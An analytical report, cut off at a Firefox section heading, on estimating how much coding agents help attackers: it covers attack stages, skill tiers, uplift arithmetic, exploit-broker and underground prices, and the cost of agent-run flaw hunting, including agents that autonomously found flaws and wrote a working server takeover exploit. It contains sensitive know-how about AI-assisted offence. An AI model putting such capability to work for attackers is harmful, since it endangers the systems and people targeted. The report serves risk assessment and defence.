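# How Much Coding Agents Help Malware Authors: Estimates from Exploit Prices, Bug Bounties, Hacking Contests and Trials

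## What has to be measured: attackers, exploits and uplift

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs code, uses tools and works through a task in many steps. Programmers use coding agents to build and repair software, but attackers can also use them to write malicious programs, search code for security flaws or turn known flaws into working attacks. Criminals and intelligence services did all of this before language models existed, so what matters is how much an agent adds to what a given attacker could already do, which researchers call uplift. They have looked for uplift in the prices that brokers pay for attack code, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, hacking contests, trials with volunteers and records of real attacks.

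Unlike earlier chatbots, agents carry out the work themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave Anthropic's agent Claude Code a set of hacking challenges from an earlier trial at the research organisation RAND. Participants in that trial had used 2025 chatbots and almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, from prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

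### Flaws, exploits and malware

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Well-protected targets such as phones often require an exploit chain, which is several exploits combined to defeat all of the target's protections.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet patched, so nobody can defend against it by updating. An n-day is already public and usually has a patch, but many users have not installed it. Most public vulnerabilities have an entry, called a CVE, in a shared catalogue. An attacker with an n-day has a large head start on one hunting for a zero-day, because somebody else has already found the flaw and the patch often shows where it is.

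Malware is software written to do harm once it runs on a victim's machine. An attacker may deliver it through an exploit, send it as an attachment that an employee opens, or log in with a stolen password and install it by hand.

### The stages of an attack

Criminals who want to extort money from a company by encrypting its files first need a way in. This could be an exploit against an internet-facing server, a stolen password, or a phone call that persuades the help desk to reset one. They then run their own code on the machine they have reached. That machine rarely holds anything valuable, so they collect more passwords, gain administrator rights and spread to other computers while trying to stay hidden. Finally, they copy data out, encrypt the company's files and demand payment.

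Security teams label these stages with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its top-level categories are tactics, which *ATT&CK Tactics*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, defines as the "why" of an attacker's action. Getting in is Initial Access, running code is Execution, spreading is Lateral Movement and the damage is Impact. Each tactic covers a set of techniques, the particular methods attackers use. The current version for company networks has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's October 2026 *Updates*. Older studies count 14 tactics because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in its April 2026 *Updates*.

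The stages matter for measurement because an attack fails if any stage it needs fails. If *q*ᵢ is the chance of getting through stage *i*, given that the earlier stages worked, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ. An agent that raises the chance at one stage from 10% to 50% makes the whole attack five times as likely to succeed, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% makes the attack only about 6% more likely to succeed. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), is based on this reasoning. It looks for the bottlenecks, the stages that have traditionally taken attackers the most time, effort or expertise, and proposes measuring how much AI reduces what each one takes.

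### Writing malware is a different job from developing exploits

MITRE's ATT&CK lists malware and exploits separately under *Develop Capabilities*. The malware entry covers payloads, backdoors, tools for use after a break-in and the means of controlling infected machines remotely. The exploits entry covers code that uses a bug to make hardware or software behave in unintended ways. Much of a malicious program is ordinary software that reads files, encrypts them and sends data over a network, and a competent programmer can write those parts. Exploit development takes a rarer skill, because the developer has to find or understand a flaw in somebody else's program and use it to gain control reliably.

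Many malware authors can do without that skill. MITRE notes that attackers may buy, steal or download exploits instead of developing them, or buy access to a network that somebody else has already broken into. Incident data suggest that attackers often get in without an exploit. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the way in for 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, and voice phishing for 11%. In ransomware cases the most common way in, at 30%, was a prior compromise, such as access handed on by an earlier intruder. The yearly breach report from the telecoms company Verizon, which draws on wider data, put the share for exploits at 31%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

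So roughly two thirds of intrusions began without an exploit. Attackers also use exploits later in an attack, for instance to gain higher privileges, so the remaining third somewhat understates the role of exploits. But it overstates the role of exploit development, because many attackers can use an exploit that one person wrote.

Most of the available data nonetheless measure exploit development. Broker prices, bug bounties and time-to-exploit figures all concern vulnerabilities and the code that uses them, as do a large share of contest challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed the same imbalance in AI evaluations, which focus heavily on exploitation and cover little reconnaissance, evasion or persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in).

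The mismatch can make an estimate too high or too low. If agents doubled the number of exploit-led intrusions and changed nothing else, total intrusions in Mandiant's data would rise by 32%, so reading the result as a doubling of cybercrime would overstate the increase about threefold. If an agent were useless at exploits but saved a malware author three weeks of programming, every exploit-based measure would show no benefit. Attackers can also download malware free or rent it as a service, so an agent that writes a mediocre file-encryptor adds little for someone who can rent a good one. A figure for exploit development could therefore be higher or lower than the help that malware authors get. Using it to estimate that help requires a further argument about which attackers lacked an exploit in the first place.

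### Skill tiers

Some attackers lack more than others. The most widely used scale for comparing them comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft. The scale sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which RAND reprinted in a later report on protecting AI research secrets.

| Tier | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
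|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure (or, for insiders, access) | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees |
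| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one row. A skilled gang that uses an old exploit indiscriminately across the internet is running an OC1 operation. Attackers in low tiers also have more options than you would expect from their budgets. Experts whom RAND consulted rated several methods as feasible even for OC1, including the use of exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking people into helping). These methods work mainly because defenders make mistakes.

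Nevo and colleagues accept that a single scale is a simplification. It treats money, skill, staff and infrastructure as rising together, which they don't necessarily do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) instead sorts attackers by motive, and describes cyberterrorists as a group that can be fairly well funded but technically weak. Coding agents make this gap between money and skill more important, because they let an attacker buy something like skill. They help much less with the other things that set OC4 and OC5 apart, such as legal cover or the ability to intercept communications.

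### Uplift and its forms

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Researchers cannot observe both outcomes, because one person cannot make the same first attempt both with and without an agent. They have to estimate what would have happened without AI, ideally by randomly assigning similar people to work with or without an agent.

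They also have to decide what "without" means. One AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". That baseline includes search engines and free hacking software, and could generously be read to include last year's free models. The paper criticises the framework for not defining how much uplift counts as material. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND researchers apply "uplift" to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next. An agent's gain could be small compared with its predecessor and enormous compared with no AI, and both would be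 called uplift.

In the table below, the subscript 0 marks the attacker without AI and 1 the same attacker with it.

| What changes | As a difference | As a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt, *p* | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | *p*₁ / *p*₀ |
| Time to finish the task, *t* | *t*₀ − *t*₁ | *t*₀ / *t*₁ |
| Cost per success, *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of an attempt | *c*₀/*p*₀ − *c*₁/*p*₁ | (*c*₀/*p*₀) / (*c*₁/*p*₁) |
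| Number of people able to attack, *N* | *N*₁ − *N*₀ | *N*₁ / *N*₀ |
| Number of targets within reach, *T* | *T*₁ − *T*₀ | *T*₁ / *T*₀ |

The cost line divides by *p* because an attacker who keeps trying needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success, if the attempts are independent. Nevo and colleagues point out that a state that already has tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than the full cost of building that capability, so the saving from an agent depends on which of the two costs a researcher starts from. The last two lines also require judgement. Researchers must decide how likely success has to be before a person counts as "able", and a plain count of targets gives a bakery the same weight as a bank.

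*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of uplift, whose names recur in this field. Efficacy uplift is the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀. Volume uplift compares the number of attacks launched (actors times attempts per actor) with and without AI. Target uplift is the ability to go after larger, more valuable or better defended victims. The paper's risk models are based on expected harm, which is the product of actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per success. Rodriguez and colleagues make a coarser distinction between capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at greater scale.

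The same result can sound reassuring when reported as a difference and alarming when reported as a ratio. Suppose a thousand novices each try to break into a system and two succeed, but twenty of the thousand would have succeeded with a coding agent. The agent raises the chance of success from 0.2% to 2%, which is a gain of 1.8 percentage points, or a tenfold increase. If an attempt costs $100 in time and tools without the agent and $60 with it, the cost per success falls from $50,000 to $3,000, a factor of nearly 17.

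A hundred professionals whose success rate rises from 60% to 75% gain 15 points, more than eight times the novices' gain, yet their ratio is only 1.25. It could never have passed 1.67, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Ratios therefore make experts' gains look small. The two groups have similar numbers of additional break-ins, 18 for the novices and 15 for the professionals, so the comparison depends on how many people of each kind there are and whom they attack. A hundred thousand novices with the same 1.8-point gain would account for 1,800 more break-ins.

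Small gains from a low base are also hard to detect, so a trial that finds no significant uplift may have missed a tenfold one. With fifty novices in each group, the most likely result would be no successes without the agent and one or none with it, which would not be statistically distinguishable from chance.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about the top tiers in biology. Well-resourced actors may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms because they already have specialist staff and advanced infrastructure. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, and the arithmetic above is a good reason to do the same for hackers.

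### Gross and net uplift

All of these formulas hold the defender still. Real defenders use coding agents too, to find flaws before attackers do, write patches and watch networks. Gross uplift is the attacker's gain when only the attacker has AI. Net uplift is the gain once both sides have it. If *p*(*a*, *d*) is the attacker's chance of success, with *a* and *d* equal to 1 when the attacker or the defender has AI and 0 otherwise, then

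gross uplift = *p*(1, 0) − *p*(0, 0)

net uplift = *p*(1, 1) − *p*(0, 0)

In the invented case, the novices' gross uplift was 1.8 points. If defenders' agents cut the assisted novices' success rate from 2% to 0.5%, net uplift is 0.3 points. If they cut it to 0.1%, net uplift is negative and the novices succeed less often than they did before anybody had an agent, although the gross ratio is still 10.

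Laboratory tests mostly measure gross uplift, because their targets are vulnerable systems that nobody is guarding. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own challenges and call for tests with active defenders, which cost more and give results that depend on the defenders' skill. Counts of real attacks come closer to measuring net uplift, since real companies respond, but these counts also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Test scores can therefore rise steeply while recorded incidents stay flat, even if both measurements are correct.

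Nobody has a general estimate of the net figure, and a single value may not exist. Lohn collected nine existing arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, asked how AI would alter each, and concluded that the field is too multifaceted for a single answer. The net figure also differs by target. A large bank can pay skilled staff to watch its network around the clock and equip them with agents. A small firm gains nothing from its software supplier's use of agents until somebody installs the resulting patch, so for attacks on that firm the net figure stays close to the gross one.

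## Zero-day prices: what exploit brokers pay and what it reveals

Exploit prices seem to reflect the abilities of both attackers and defenders, because people who trade zero-days have money at stake and must consider both how hard a target is to break and how soon its maker will fix it. If coding agents made exploits much easier to build, you would expect prices to fall. But most published prices are advertisements, and even a genuine price depends on several factors that AI could push in opposite directions.

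### How the market works

The sellers are freelance researchers, small firms and defence contractors with their own research teams. Some sell directly to a government, while others go through an exploit broker, a firm that buys zero-day exploits and resells them, mostly to governments. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, explains why governments don't develop all their exploits themselves. The US National Security Agency wants exploits that keep working in secret, so it is reluctant to share them with agencies that might expose them in a short operation. The FBI often needs access only until it has made an arrest, and it may have to defend its methods in court. Many other agencies could use exploits but lack the size or skills to develop them.

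Makers of government spyware also buy exploits. The email archive of one of them, the Italian company Hacking Team, leaked in 2015, and Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used the emails to reconstruct its purchases. The emails show that the trade had fairly ordinary purchasing rules.

An exploit's price depends heavily on how many customers will share it. Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, sold exploits for the browser plug-in Adobe Flash to Hacking Team for $39,000 to $45,000 each and remained free to sell them to others. He charged about three times as much for exclusive rights, which suggests that he often resold the same exploit. Other sellers gave smaller discounts for shared use. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive use.

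Buyers also worry about paying for an exploit that does not work or soon stops working. Hacking Team appears to have bought a fake Microsoft Office exploit from one seller. It tested Toropov's first exploit for three days. It agreed to pay roughly half the price at once and the rest over the next two months, as long as Adobe had not patched the flaw. The broker Netragard similarly split the price for anything above $40,000, and charged less if a patch arrived before the last instalment.

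Under these terms, one price can cover more than one exploit. In April 2015 Hacking Team agreed to pay Toropov $39,000 for a Flash exploit. A patch closed the flaw within a month, and he supplied a replacement for free. In all, he delivered four exploits for three agreed prices totalling $124,000, or $31,000 per exploit.

Brokers take a commission of about 15% to 17%, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a collection of roughly 150 price records that AI research agents compiled. The developer of an exploit that sells for $100,000 would therefore receive about $84,000.

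### Advertised offers and confirmed sales

The highest published prices are offers. In 2024, Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, published a list offering $5 million to $7 million for an exploit chain that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a study of attacks on network equipment, reproduces the list as it stood in April 2026, with the 2024 prices unchanged. Crowdfense offers up to $1.5 million for a chain against the Chrome browser on a desktop computer and $100,000 for an exploit for a Cisco or Fortinet firewall. The lowest listed price is $50,000, for exploits against home routers and similar equipment.

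Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, advertised a much higher price in September 2023, up to $20 million for an exploit chain against an iPhone or Android phone. An offer like this costs a broker nothing until somebody meets its conditions, and it brings publicity in the meantime.

A criminal case shows much more clearly what Operation Zero pays. Peter Williams, an executive at the US defence contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to the broker between 2022 and 2025. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia (*Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*).

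The $1.3 million for eight components averages $162,500 each. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* compares that average with the $20 million offer and concludes that the advertised ceiling was 124 times what the broker paid. This overstates the gap, because $1.3 million is only what prosecutors could show Williams had received. Court documents described in Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* show higher agreed prices: about $240,000 for the first tool, $2 million for one in December 2023 and $500,000 for one in June 2025. If all eight contracts totaled $4 million, the other five averaged roughly $250,000.

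Staged payment probably explains much of the difference between the money promised and the money paid. Operation Zero agreed to pay $300,000 of the $500,000 in one sum and the rest in two instalments, and Williams had banked the first payment when the FBI confronted him. The $20 million offer was also for a different product, a complete phone chain, while Williams sold components whose targets the court documents do not name. In the documents' only direct comparison, the $2 million contract was consistent with a bounty that the broker had advertised three months earlier.

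Williams was an unusual seller because he had not paid to develop the tools, he dealt under a false name, and his employer, Trenchant, sold such tools to its own customers. He told the FBI that just two of the eight were worth about $35 million, potentially the revenue Trenchant lost. The court set total restitution at $11.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. A sale price can fall anywhere between the exploit's cost to the seller and its value to the buyer. That range is very wide for stolen tools, so their price is a poor guide to either.

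| Exploit | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone or Android chain, Operation Zero | Up to $20 million | Offer, 2023 |
| iPhone chain, Crowdfense | $5–7 million | Offer, 2024 |
| Desktop Chrome chain, Crowdfense | Up to $1.5 million | Offer, 2024 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall, Crowdfense | Up to $100,000 | Offer, 2024 |
| One tool stolen by Williams | $2 million | Signed contract, 2023 |
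| All eight tools stolen by Williams | About $4 million | Signed contracts, 2022–25 |
| All eight tools stolen by Williams | At least $1.3 million | Money received |
| Adobe Reader, sold to Hacking Team | $80,500 (asking price $100,000) | Sale, 2014 |
| Adobe Flash, sold to Hacking Team | $39,000–45,000 | Sales, 2013–15 |

Prices discussed in negotiations are easy to mistake for sale prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists two Hacking Team negotiations as completed sales, one for a Windows exploit at $95,000 and one for a pair of Adobe Reader and Windows exploits at about $200,000. Tsyrklevich found signs that Hacking Team never bought the Windows exploit, and reports that it lost interest in the pair when it learned the price.

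The confirmed sales are also an unusual sample, because they became public through a leak and a prosecution. Many vendors sold only to governments and refused to deal with Hacking Team, while others offered it overpriced or outdated exploits. Netragard told the company that exclusive rights to an iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million, which was more than it could afford. The cheap Flash deals therefore reflect what a second-tier buyer could get, and sales at the top of the market that stayed secret may well have been closer to the advertised prices.

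### Prices were rising before agents arrived

The maximum prices that exploit brokers advertise rose by about 44% a year, according to the compilation's summary of *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022). At that rate, a price grows sixfold in five years. Crowdfense's maximum price for a phone exploit chain grew more slowly, from $3 million in 2019 to between $5 million and $7 million in 2024, or 11% to 18% a year.

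These increases came before coding agents could build serious exploits, so they had other causes. Likely ones include better-protected phones and growing demand from governments. Any estimate of AI's effect on prices now has to account for this trend. A price that stays flat for a year ends up 10% to 31% below where the earlier growth rates would have put it. Crowdfense's listed prices stayed flat from 2024 to April 2026, which might mean that exploits became cheaper relative to the trend, or only that the company didn't update its web page.

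Prices also depend on how long an exploit lasts. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Ablon and Bogart, used a small private dataset to put the life of privately held zero-days at 6.9 years. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that this figure almost certainly overstates how long such exploits would survive in 2026. Individual lifetimes also vary a great deal. Two of Toropov's Flash exploits lasted about a year and a half after Hacking Team bought them, and another lasted less than a month.

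### Why a price alone cannot reveal uplift

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose that at price *P* developers are willing to supply *A·P^s* exploits and buyers want *B·P^(−d)* of them. *A* is larger when exploits are easier to produce, *B* is larger when buyers have more use for them, and *s* and *d* describe how strongly each side responds to price. The market settles where the two quantities are equal:

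*A·P^s* = *B·P^(−d)*, so *P* = (*B*/*A*)^(1/(*s*+*d*))

If *s* = *d* = 1, the price is the square root of *B*/*A* and the number of exploits sold is the square root of *A* × *B*. In this example, *A* and *B* both start at 1.

Suppose AI doubles the supply of exploits but also helps other people find the same flaws, so that each exploit lasts seven months instead of ten. A buyer who values every month of access equally will pay 30% less, so demand falls to 0.7 of its old level. The new price is √(0.7/2), or 0.59 of the old one. If AI instead mainly helps software makers find and patch flaws, and so halves attackers' supply, the price rises to √2, or 1.41 times its old level.

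Falling exploit prices could mean that attackers have gained, and rising prices that they have lost, but other changes also produce the same price movements.

| What happens | *A* | *B* | Price | Exploits sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles supply and shortens exploit life | 2 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| AI-assisted patching halves supply | 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Demand falls to 0.35 and supply stays the same | 1 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
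| Supply and demand both double | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A price of 0.59 can accompany either an 18% rise in exploits sold or a 41% fall. The fall could mean that buyers have given up on exploits because defenders patch so quickly, or that they have bought coding agents and now build exploits themselves, which would make attackers far more capable. In the last row, the price stays the same even though attackers have twice as many exploits.

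The effect on price also depends on the exponents. With *s* = *d* = 1, doubling supply alone cuts the price to 0.71 of its old level. If buyers respond more strongly to price (*d* = 3), it falls only to 0.84. If neither side responds much (*s* = *d* = 0.25), it falls to 0.25. A 16% fall in price could therefore reflect a doubling of supply or almost no change in it, depending on the exponents, which are hard to estimate from secret sales.

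If we knew how many exploits were sold, we could combine quantity with price to calculate *A* and *B* for any assumed *s* and *d*. Contract terms would also help. If sellers started demanding full payment upfront, or buyers insisted on spreading payment over longer warranty periods, it would be a sign that both sides expected exploits to stop working sooner. But brokers keep most of this information private, and even a good estimate of *A* would cover only exploits that reach the market, not those that attackers build and keep.

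### Half-days and the value of a secret

People in the industry interpret the current market differently. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that AI has created a new kind of product, the half-day, which is a zero-day in a program that AI models search so heavily that someone else will probably find the same flaw soon. It works as well as any other zero-day for a short time, but customers can no longer assume it will stay secret and have to consider that risk before buying.

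Leading AI companies have hired many of the best offensive researchers, d'Antoine writes, and popular software is the natural target for training models to find flaws. So the products that once justified the most expensive exploits are now the ones where someone else is most likely to discover a secret flaw. d'Antoine expects a volatile market that could swing between too many half-days and too few, and thinks a lone hacker can probably no longer make a living by perfecting one valuable exploit.

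In the model, this is the case in which supply rises and the shorter life of exploits reduces demand. d'Antoine offers no transaction prices to support it. The main evidence is a sharp rise in published CVEs, which d'Antoine accepts is an imperfect guide to the number of useful exploits. d'Antoine also has a commercial interest as the head of Margin Research, an offensive security firm, and recommends that customers form closer partnerships with the industry instead of buying finished exploits from a few suppliers.

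AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, takes the opposite view of the prices. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek argues that a phone exploit can still sell for up to $9 million, even though a model can look for flaws for pennies, because cheap discovery has made only the easy flaws worthless. Everyone who gives the same public model a similar prompt gets similar results, so nobody has an exclusive secret to sell. Flaws that ordinary tools miss remain scarce, and each improvement in the tools exposes new difficult ones. Vlcek adds that different analysis engines, run on the same code, produce lists of flaws that barely overlap.

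The price evidence for this is weak. The $7 million to $9 million that Vlcek cites matches the ceilings Crowdfense advertised in 2024. Those offers predate today's agents, so they aren't evidence that exploits have kept their value since. Even a real increase would not be conclusive, because prices also rise when patching shrinks supply or when more governments want to buy. AISLE also has a reason to prefer the scarcity explanation, since it sells a product that is supposed to find what public models miss.

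Still, both arguments imply that a flaw loses its value quickly once a widely available model can find it. They differ over how many valuable flaws those models still cannot find, and on that question the evidence has begun to favour d'Antoine. In October 2026, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) described how the security company XBOW used a public model to build a three-bug Chrome exploit chain in six days. The chain let XBOW run code on Windows, and Google has since fixed all three flaws.

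Desktop Chrome chains are among the most expensive items on Crowdfense's list, so public models can now help skilled people build exploits at the top of the market. We cannot infer from one chain how many more there are to find. If agents produced such chains regularly, the price of a Chrome exploit and the time it stays usable should fall. If a new broker list still offered $1.5 million, that would be some evidence that agents are not producing them regularly.

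### Which attackers these prices describe

Broker prices are mostly relevant to state hackers. One iPhone exploit chain at Crowdfense's price would use up at least half of the $10 million budget of an operation by a leading state group (OC4 on RAND's scale). An OC3 operation, with up to $1 million, could afford a few firewall exploits but no phone chain. An OC2 operation has a budget of $10,000, and nothing on Crowdfense's list costs less than $50,000. These are the prices Crowdfense pays its suppliers, and its customers presumably pay more.

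Cheaper exploits may save the richest attackers little money. TrendAI argues that firewall exploits cost far less than the access they provide is worth, since one flaw can open the networks of hundreds of victims. If an agent could build a $100,000 firewall exploit at no cost, an OC4 operation would save 1% of its maximum budget. It would save much more on a phone exploit chain. Getting exploits faster or having more of them might matter more to these attackers than saving money.

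An agent could make a bigger difference to a group that has money but no access to the exploit market. Even Hacking Team, which sold to governments, struggled to find good suppliers. A criminal gang with the same budget would have more trouble, because brokers such as Crowdfense sell to selected institutions. If the gang used an agent to build an exploit that no broker would have sold it, its uplift would be large, but broker prices may not change because the gang was never a customer.

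### What ordinary criminals buy

Criminals have their own markets on underground forums and messaging channels, where Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted 547 listings to buy or sell exploits between January 2023 and September 2024. According to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*, exploits that let an attacker run code remotely cost $100,000 on average. Prices in 2026 look similar. In May a seller asked $80,000 for a zero-day in Joomla, a program for running websites, according to Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026). These are asking prices, and Kaspersky warned that scams are common and that it is hard to tell which exploits work.

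The security firm BI.ZONE studied zero-day advertisements on underground sites from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the advertisements and WordPress, mostly its third-party plug-ins, for 15%. Some deals closed in less than six hours. The study is also relevant to the half-day argument, because 77% of the flaws on offer never received a public description, according to *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (CNews, 2026).

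The 77% figure is evidence that many advertised flaws stay out of public view, but it doesn't measure how many of them exist. If AI models were quickly rediscovering most secret flaws, more of the flaws on sale should have appeared in public catalogues. But scams are common, and an invented flaw will never get a CVE. Some of the advertisements were also recent, and a vague description is hard to match to a CVE even when the flaw is real.

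Zero-days are expensive, and most criminals can do without them. Fuentes and Lee, in *Old Vulnerabilities, New AI Era, Amplified Risk*, examined forum posts from January 2023 to January 2026 and found steady demand for n-day exploits. About 70% of the exploits buyers requested were for flaws more than two years old, and nearly 8% were for flaws 10 to 15 years old. In February 2026, more than 270,000 systems were still exposed to SMBGhost, a Windows flaw from 2020.

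Fuentes and Lee give a range of $500 to $115,000 for exploits on sale, but their table includes Cisco exploits at up to $150,000 and one product at more than $1 million. In one post, a seller asked $10,000 for an exploit of a known Windows flaw and $150,000 for a Windows zero-day. The two exploits may have differed in other ways, but the fifteenfold gap gives some idea of how much more a seller expects for a zero-day. Another seller asked $2,000 for an exploit of a known flaw in FortiWeb, a product that protects websites.

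N-day prices are a better measure than zero-day prices of the help a coding agent could give an ordinary criminal. The flaw is already public, so the buyer is largely paying for someone else's skill in turning it into working code. Vlcek accepts that this work has become easy to automate and has lost most of its value, but argues that this is not true of finding difficult flaws. If so, asking prices for n-day exploits should be falling. Fuentes and Lee report that demand remained strong until January 2026, but they combine three years of listings and give no yearly prices, so their data cannot show whether prices fell.

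Criminals also have other options, which limit how much an agent can save them. Trend Micro's *Trends and Shifts in the Underground N-Day Exploit Market* found exploit subscription services aimed at less experienced buyers, and noted that sellers sometimes give old exploits away. Some criminals instead buy ready-made access to networks. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) found that asking prices for this access rose in the second half of 2025, and that sellers concentrated more on large organisations.

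A criminal who could have bought that FortiWeb exploit saves at most $2,000 by having an agent reproduce it, plus the time and risk of dealing with a stranger who may be a fraud. The $2,000 is twice the budget of an OC1 operation but a small expense for an established gang. An agent can also work on any public flaw for which the attacker can find an unpatched target, including flaws for which nobody is selling an exploit. The saving could be much larger in those cases, but forum prices do not cover them.

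## What it costs an agent to find and exploit a flaw

An attacker who builds an exploit with a coding agent pays for model use instead of paying a seller's asking price. Several companies and academic groups have recorded this cost, and it is often low enough to attract news coverage. The amounts are hard to compare because researchers counted suspected flaws in one experiment, confirmed flaws in another and working attacks in a third.

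### Cost per confirmed flaw

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, propose a cost model that keeps these products apart. An agent first generates candidates, which are places in the code where it suspects a flaw:

*G* = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tools

Tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies bill, and "tools" covers the computers that build and run the target. Somebody must then validate the candidates by reproducing each one and discarding duplicates and false alarms. This costs *K*, the number of candidates times the hours and hourly wage for each. Proving impact, which costs *I*, means showing that an attacker could do something useful with the flaw. If there are *N* candidates, a share *s* of them are real security flaws and a share *e* of those are exploitable, then

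cost per confirmed flaw = (*G* + *K*) / (*N* × *s*)

cost per exploitable flaw = (*G* + *K* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*)

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, each using a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At the prices Anthropic charged for its model Claude Opus 4.6, the runs cost $7,500. If they produce 200 candidate flaws, each candidate costs $37.50. If an expert paid $150 an hour then spends an hour checking each candidate and finds that 40 are real, the cost per confirmed flaw is $937.50, 25 times the cost per candidate. If the expert spends another eight hours on each confirmed flaw and finds that ten are exploitable, the total cost per exploitable flaw is $8,550.

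The model covers a defender's costs, including those of writing and reviewing patches, which attackers don't have. Attackers can also stop checking possible flaws once they find one that works, while a software maker has to check them all.

### The $50 flaw in OpenBSD

The best-known cost figures come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), in which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced this model in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners, so attackers could not simply buy it at these prices. In each run, the researchers put an agent in a sealed environment with a program's source code and gave it a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. They started different agents on different files, taking first the files that the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs.

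A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. They turned up a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash machines over the network, and several dozen other findings. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, so each finding cost at most $417 to $833. This covers only generating the findings, because Anthropic did not publish the hours its staff and contractors spent validating them.

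The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, and people have quoted that as the cost of finding it. Carlini and colleagues warn that the number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. An attacker with $50 could have paid for two or three average runs. At the campaign's overall rate, those runs would have had a 6% to 12% chance of finding anything and about a 0.25% chance of finding that particular flaw.

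The flaw also only crashes the machine, so it can't be used to install malware. A campaign on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, but Carlini and colleagues think the one they describe in detail would be hard to turn into an exploit. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found flaws that outsiders could trigger remotely, but the model could not exploit any of them remotely. In FreeBSD, however, the model found a flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of a server, with no human help after the first prompt. The ratio of exploits to flaws found varies a lot between programs.

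### Firefox: from reports to exploits

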